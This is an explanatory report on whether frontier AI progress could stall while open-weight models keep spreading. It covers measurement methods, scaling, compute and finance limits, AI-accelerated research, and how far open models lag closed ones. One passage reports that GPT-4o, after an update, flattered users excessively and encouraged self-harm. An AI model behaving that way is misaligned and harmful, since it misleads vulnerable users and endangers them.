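# Could AI progress plateau while open-weight models keep spreading, and what would follow?

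## What would count as a plateau, and what is an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A plateau is a period of years in which the most capable AI models improve little or not at all. Progress could plateau while people kept copying, running and adapting the models already published. The word "plateau" covers several situations, and the effects on AI companies, the economy and public safety would depend on which models had stalled and why.

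AI progress has not plateaued as of December 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains among publicly released models in the skills that AI research requires. Any claims about what would follow from a plateau are therefore conditional.

### Weights, training and inference

Today's language models and image generators are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training software sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them, a very large number of times. The finished weights are a list of billions or even trillions of numbers, which fits in a set of computer files.

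The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples, on people's ratings of its answers, or on automatic rewards for correct results in mathematics and programming. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour.

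Inference means running the trained model to get output, without changing its weights. A language model handles text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and every token takes computation, so running costs grow with use. Developers have also learned to get better answers by letting a model produce intermediate reasoning steps first, which takes more computation at inference. Users can therefore improve performance somewhat by using more computing power, even with the same weights.

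Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is particularly important for open models. It costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can spread the abilities of the best models but cannot directly advance them.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Users send text to the company's service and receive text back, but the company keeps the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one where users cannot inspect what happens between input and output, which may involve one or several models, along with filters and other components.

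The same paper requires an open-weight model to come with its complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a description of the network's architecture, and enough code to run it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026, is a current example. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the term implies no particular standard for training data, training code or licence. Lambert (2026) says in *Open Language Models* that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion.

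Open source is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, it also requires the parameters (including weights), the full training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few releases meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. Lambert uses a simpler test of weights, data and code, and counts Olmo 3, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as fully open. Lambert helped build Ai2's Olmo family.

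If developers stop work, the difference between open-weight and open-source models starts to matter in practice. Both give people the finished model, but only an open-source release includes the instructions for making another. With those instructions and the money for chips, someone could start again with different data or a different design.

Image generators follow the same pattern. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 5.6 billion weights, which the company released in October 2026. The release contains a base version for further training and a faster version that makes a picture in fewer steps. At two bytes per weight, the file is 11.2 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and some loss of quality, halves that to 5.6 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and one of the compressed versions runs on a consumer graphics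 card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Black Forest Labs also sells access to the model through its own service, so a model can be both downloadable and a commercial product.

Some open-weight models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, 500 times as many. At two bytes each, they would take up 5,600 gigabytes. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) describes it as impractical to run on the user's own hardware. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent it from a company with a data centre, but they can choose among companies and don't have to rent from Moonshot.

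### Four situations that people call a plateau

The frontier means the most capable models at a given date. It could stall in several ways, each with different consequences for anyone relying on downloaded models.

In the plainest case, the best model in existence stops improving. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call this "progress stalls" in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, and consider it one of four plausible scenarios. Larger training runs and more powerful reasoning could bring diminishing returns, developers could run short of computing power or other inputs, investment could drop sharply, or major new ideas could fail to arrive. They compare the scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The comparison is useful partly because air travel kept growing after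 aircraft stopped getting faster. Similarly, in the scenario as summarised by The Northlines, a news site, existing AI capabilities continue to spread and people continue to build applications on them.

Outsiders would have trouble confirming a plateau. The best model may be unreleased, and evidence about it is hard to publish. The evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A company whose progress had ended would have its own commercial reasons to keep quiet.

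Progress could also stall only at the public frontier, while laboratories hold stronger models. In a small-scale precedent recounted by RedMonk, Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model publicly available because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. A long stretch of such decisions would look exactly like the end of progress to ordinary users, and public evaluations could not distinguish the two. But this kind of plateau would be much less stable, since a single company could end it by releasing a model, and laboratories would still be using the unreleased capability internally.

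A third possibility is that base models stop improving while post-training continues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas they previously came mostly from larger models and more data. A base-model stall could therefore be obvious in some fields and pass almost unnoticed in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. The stall might appear first in fields without such checks. More organisations can also train an existing model further than can pre-train a new one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*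 that the French company Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, and that its scores in coding and cyber defence rose.

Finally, progress may slow without stopping. The OECD scenarios treat this as a separate case and compare it with antibiotic discovery, which boomed from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has a similar case called "Slow Burn". This hardly counts as a plateau, because a few years of slow improvement can still add up to a considerable change, and open developers would still be following models that keep improving.

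Whether progress has slowed also depends on the ruler. Two are in common use. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the equation behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

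Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. With α_b set to 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 88% if its capability is two units above. Epoch AI finds the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best fit a large table of scores.

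Lewis objects that the S-curve is an assumption, one that determines what counts as an equal step. The ECI has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, and Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend on different scales. If so, "AI progress has slowed by half" has no definite meaning without a stated scale.

The objection is weaker against the claim that progress has stopped, because that claim requires only that no new model ranks above the old ones. Lewis accepts that benchmarks rank models roughly correctly, even if they cannot measure how far apart the models are. The main risk is mistaking a test's ceiling for a halt in progress. Scores must flatten as they approach 100%, even if models keep improving, so flat results show a halt only if the tests still had room for higher scores.

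### Paying for the next model and keeping the last one

Discussions of an AI slowdown often conflate whether anyone will pay for better models with whether people can keep the ones they have.

Each better model requires a new decision to spend money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Publishing the weights is a separate decision, and companies change their minds about it. According to RedMonk, Meta released its Llama models openly, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model, then promised to open it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build fully open models, warns organisations that depend on other people's open weights that the developer may stop publishing or publish on worse terms.

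An open-weight model can stay in use without any further decision by its maker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

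Released weights keep working without their developer, which is a problem for safety but protects users. If Zhipu closed, every copy of GLM-5.3 would still work, and running it would cost only the hardware and electricity, whereas if Anthropic closed, access to Claude would end unless someone took over the service. An organisation can also train its copy further, but *Project Greenhouse* points out that it cannot rebuild the model with a different mix of data or a different architecture unless the developer has also published the materials used to make it, so it may eventually be unable to improve the model.

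Because the two questions are independent, there are four combinations.

| | New open-weight releases continue | New open-weight releases end |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier moving** | The position in December 2026. Open models improve and follow the closed ones. | Existing copies still run, but fall further behind with every new closed model. |
| **Frontier stalled** | Open developers have a fixed target to aim at, and users get new models as well as old ones. | Nobody publishes better weights. Users keep, share and adapt the copies they have. |

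Both cells in the bottom row count as a plateau with open models still in wide use, because people can keep copying existing models even when nobody releases a new one. The right-hand cell is the harder test of how useful a finished model file is.

The top left cell describes the current situation. Developers keep releasing open models; Ai2 published another family of base models, Olmicro, on 1 December, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026). Two measures describe the distance between open and closed models. The lag is the time an open model takes to reach a level that a closed model has already reached. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best open model and the best closed model on the same day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average capability gap at eight ECI points.

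The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published a scenario close to the bottom row. In it, a shortage of data limits progress, American investment stalls, and by 2027 attention has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. Its timetable has proved wrong, since it has models still struggling with basic reasoning tasks in 2026. The same events could still happen later, starting from much more capable models than the scenario assumed.

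## Is AI progress slowing, and what could stop it?

The main public measures of AI capability show no slowdown. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure and put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Time horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven.

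### How firm are the measurements?

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model on each task six times, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This only works if the set includes tasks that the model still fails. By May 2026 the older set had too few such tasks, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from the newer tasks, so comparisons with earlier measurements are approximate.

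The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the task times as large as the usual difference between people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

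In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare how well the curves predicted new data, it fitted each one to the early data only, checked its predictions against later releases (mainly those of the next six months), then added another data point and repeated the process.

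On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. None of the eight curves tested levels off, and six can only run straight or bend upwards. The test could therefore detect acceleration well but was poorly suited to detecting an approaching ceiling.

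Models have improved much less at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee.

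The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) converts ECI scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and gets 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September. OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's is 177 times shorter, or about nine. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Critics have replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the companies' estimates. Even so, a gap this large means that progress in ordinary work could stall while programming scores kept climbing.

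### The S-curve argument

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date, σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses, and γ is the ceiling that horizons approach. They chose the values of γ, δ₁ and δ₂ that minimised the squared error across 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

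That date implies a ceiling, because an S-curve of this type is at exactly half its maximum at the inflection point. Around then, METR measured time horizons of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling at around four hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that level before the paper came out, with a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, as quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

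The single S-curve soon proved wrong, but the original exponential was also too low. A seven-month doubling time starting from o3 gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026, less than half of what METR measured on its new tasks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which overall capability is a product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

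In this version of the forecast, the base model and reasoning ability each follow a separate S-curve. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. A product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points provably grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and levels off only after the last inflection point. Apparently smooth exponential growth could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and it would end when the breakthroughs stopped.

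Measurements since July show no flattening. But almost no data could rule out the general idea, because any new breakthrough can be counted as another S-curve in the product. To test it, forecasters would have to name the components in advance and predict when each would level off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They also acknowledge that the comparison with METR's exponential is unfair, because the two methods minimise different errors. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

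The dispute is hard to settle because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. The growth rate of an S-curve is

growth rate = k × (1 − h/γ)

where k is the rate at the very start. Suppose that a horizon at first doubles every four months. At 1% of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened to 4.04 months, and at 10% of the ceiling to 4.4 months. It reaches eight months only when the horizon is halfway to the ceiling. Nobody could see the difference between 4 and 4.4 months in data where a single horizon may be wrong by a factor of two. METR gives a similar reason for not relying on S-curves: with only the left-hand side to go on, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

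The inflection point also depends on the units. Lewis's objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps applies directly here, because Ge and colleagues measured progress in hours rather than doublings. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress combined when measured in hours, but it was about 1.3 doublings. Taking the logarithm of an S-curve removes the inflection point, because the resulting curve slows down from the beginning.

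In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their results suggest that some of the early doublings required less improvement in AI ability than later ones.

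Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the S-curve forecast with repeated predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and with United Nations projections in which falling birth rates soon steadied. The essay proposes that people who have no theory of what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is then t/(T + t). Counting from 2019, AI progress has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%. The essay accepts that this rule is a last resort, and a good deal is known about the inputs to AI.

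### Earlier predictions of a wall

The best-known reports that AI had hit a wall appeared in November 2024, the same month in which Ge and colleagues place the inflection point for base models. The Information and then Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The reports were about pre-training, and they hold up fairly well on that subject. But reasoning models had just arrived, and Epoch AI later dated the acceleration to roughly the same period, so the trouble with pre-training did not mean that AI as a whole was stalling.

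In May 2025 Epoch AI made a more careful prediction, this time about reasoning. Developers had been increasing the computing power they used for reasoning training about tenfold every few months, which was possible because they started from a small base. Epoch AI argued that within a year or so, reasoning training would use as much computing power as the biggest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and the gains would probably slow.

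Time horizons were still doubling quickly when the year ended. The arithmetic could still be right, because the leading companies do not publish how they divide their computing power between pre-training and reasoning. They may have reached the limit and found improvements elsewhere.

Progress looked less impressive at the time than it does in hindsight. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in August 2025 that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps. Eight-hour horizons had seemed possible by then but had not arrived. Yet the horizon's doubling time had already fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February. The 2024 reports and the 2025 forecast each identified a real limit on one way of improving models, but developers found other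 ways before the limit slowed the overall trend. A lasting plateau would probably require a constraint on several methods at once.

### Diminishing returns to computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the obvious candidate, because developers need it for pre-training, reasoning training and experiments alike. The returns to it diminish in a fairly regular way. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of the models. If a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger network and more text, the law comes to roughly

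loss = 1.69 + 0.25 × C^−0.15

where C is compute as a multiple of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. Only the remaining part can shrink.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.940 | |
| 10 | 0.177 | 1.867 | 0.073 |
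| 100 | 0.125 | 1.815 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 1.779 | 0.037 |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above and yields about 30% less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a frontier training run now costs about $500 million. At constant chip prices, two more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $50 billion.

Under the formula, gains shrink smoothly as scale increases and never stop suddenly. A plateau comes when nobody can or will pay for the next increase. The formula also covers only pre-training, and loss is a poor guide to usefulness. A fall of 0.05 in loss may make no difference to one task but make another possible.

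Developers have so far overcome diminishing returns by spending exponentially more. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the compute behind frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or grew four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If growth fell to 2.2-fold a year, the same increase would take almost three years, and improvements that depend on compute would arrive about half as fast.

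### Training data

Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with ten times the compute should train on about three times as much text. The amount of text people write does not triple every year or two, which is why many plateau scenarios, including the one from the Centre for Future Generations, involve a data shortage.

Developers have responded partly by buying a different kind of data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that builds environments for reinforcement learning and sells them to AI laboratories by the thousand. In each environment, a model tries a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. To build one for cross-border company buyouts, for example, a supplier would hire a specialist to assemble the documents and spreadsheets such a deal involves and define a good result.

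This gets around the shortage of text, but someone has to build each environment. That is hardest where experts disagree about what counts as success. Invertedpassion expects AI agents to take over much of the building, which would lower the cost but wouldn't make success easier to judge. A data shortage might therefore stop progress in some occupations years before others. That would fit the weak results on judgement tasks, though they could have other causes.

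### Chips, power and lead times

A company that has the money for more compute still has to wait for it. Epoch AI estimates how the wait, or lead time, grows with the size of a laboratory's investment:

| Investment in compute | What the laboratory needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
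| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI also assumes that investors will fund expansion in smaller steps rather than a thousandfold at once, because the returns are so uncertain. After each step, they will wait until the resulting models are on sale and look at the revenue before deciding on the next. Longer lead times therefore delay each decision.

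OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made its estimate from spending figures up to mid-2025, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion-dollar cluster is about 67 times as large. At a steady 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would reach it in a little over five years, around 2030. But the wait for each step grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the five steps take about 1/3, 2/3, 1, 4/3 and 5/3 of a year longer. These delays add up to five years, which matches Epoch AI's revised date of around 2035. Epoch AI allows that the effect could be half as large, which by the same calculation would give 2032 or 2033.

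The argument applies to a company's total compute and only indirectly to its largest training run. Epoch AI expected laboratories to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by devoting a larger share of their chips to training. If so, compute would start to constrain training runs between mid-2026 and mid-2027, and the fast progress of 2026 is weak evidence for or against the argument. When that constraint arrives, laboratories will also be able to run fewer experiments, which would slow the search for more efficient methods.

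Builders can sometimes beat these lead times. The company xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Governments could speed up permits, and companies can apply for them before they have raised the money. Chip factories are harder to speed up. TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the $300 billion level would require tens or hundreds of millions.

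### Finance

Epoch AI's view that investors are cautious now looks weaker than its point about lead times. Its evidence was the disbelief that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met in early 2024 when he sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). These commitments are not for a single cluster, and Anthropic must find the money to honour them. Still, a company that signs contracts on this scale is not waiting for the results of each small step, and if others do the same, compute could grow faster than Epoch AI's adjusted forecast.

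Spending so far ahead of income also makes AI progress more dependent on investors' confidence, which fell in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would hold up data centres, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). The index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

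A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares and may make lenders more cautious, but it does not by itself cancel data centres. Companies could still sell shares two weeks later, when Anthropic went public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" offering. If investment did collapse in late 2026, companies would probably finish most of the data centres already under construction, so the effect on the quality of new models might not show until 2028 or so. Of the possible causes of a plateau, a loss of funding could arrive most suddenly, and it would limit chips, data and experiments at the same time. It could also reverse if investors regained confidence.

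### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these limits rest on the assumption that a given amount of money and compute produces a roughly predictable amount of progress. AI systems that do AI research could change that by finding better methods faster than people can.

The main evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is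 multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report prevent outsiders from checking much of this. Invertedpassion adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers firmer evidence on a much smaller question. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and models do best on tasks like this one, where success is easy to measure.

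Whether AI research assistants could prevent a plateau depends on how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but support the second less, because researchers also need compute to run experiments. Davidson judges that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but such a bottleneck could still appear later.

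Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model, an improvement of 100 units leads, through better AI researchers, to a further 100r units, then 100r², and so on. If r is 1 or more, progress continues without outside help. If r is below 1, the total approaches 100/(1 − r). Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial gain of 100 would eventually become 111 to 125. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change this conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also thinks self-improvement is real but too weak to cause runaway acceleration.

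A loop of that strength would still make every dollar of compute go further and could postpone a plateau, but it could not replace compute. If chips or money stopped arriving, AI researchers would keep finding improvements for a while, but each round would be smaller than the last. If investment stalled, a plateau could be avoided only if r were close to or above 1 with compute held fixed, and the measurements so far come from a period when compute was growing quickly.

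## How far behind are open-weight models, and would they catch up if the frontier stopped?

If frontier progress stopped, the time open-weight models needed to catch up would depend largely on how far behind they were at that point. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from less than two months to ten months.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI averaged the lag over the first five months of the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dated individual models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indices. The table also includes a comparison across 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

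| Comparison | Lag behind released closed models |
|---|---|
| scaling01: Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI: average on the ECI, counting near-ties as a match | 4 months |
| scaling01: Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
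| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI: average on the ECI, requiring a higher score | 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, even if its best-estimate score was slightly lower. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

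The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the next open release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model was 64 days old, and 29 days later the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that won't use Chinese models faces about twice the lag.

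Kimi K3's two results differ because the indices weight skills differently. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The ECI covers a wider range of skills. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Lags in other fields also tend to be longer than the headline average. Epoch AI estimates lags of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

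The difference between public and private tests is harder to interpret. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American laboratories do, but still considers their models strong. Private tests can underrate open models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's score. The true lag on fresh tasks is probably longer than the public benchmarks suggest, but it may be shorter than ten months.

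The measurements also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI had found an average of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), so the later figure of four months is not a clear change. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has been longer since. In contrast, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that open developers were catching up twice as fast with each generation of models. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the era of AI agents.

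These findings are compatible because open developers can reach each milestone sooner and still be just as far behind the leader. SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era on that era's tests. By then, the closed developers had moved on to newer models, and they were also releasing them more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era.

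### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates count from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it.

The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from a frontier model's first internal use or from its public release. Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations had it from 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, a model with almost the same estimated ECI score, on 9 June. On Raschka's index, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest. That is a lag of up to five months from Fable 5's public release, or up to just over eight months from when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

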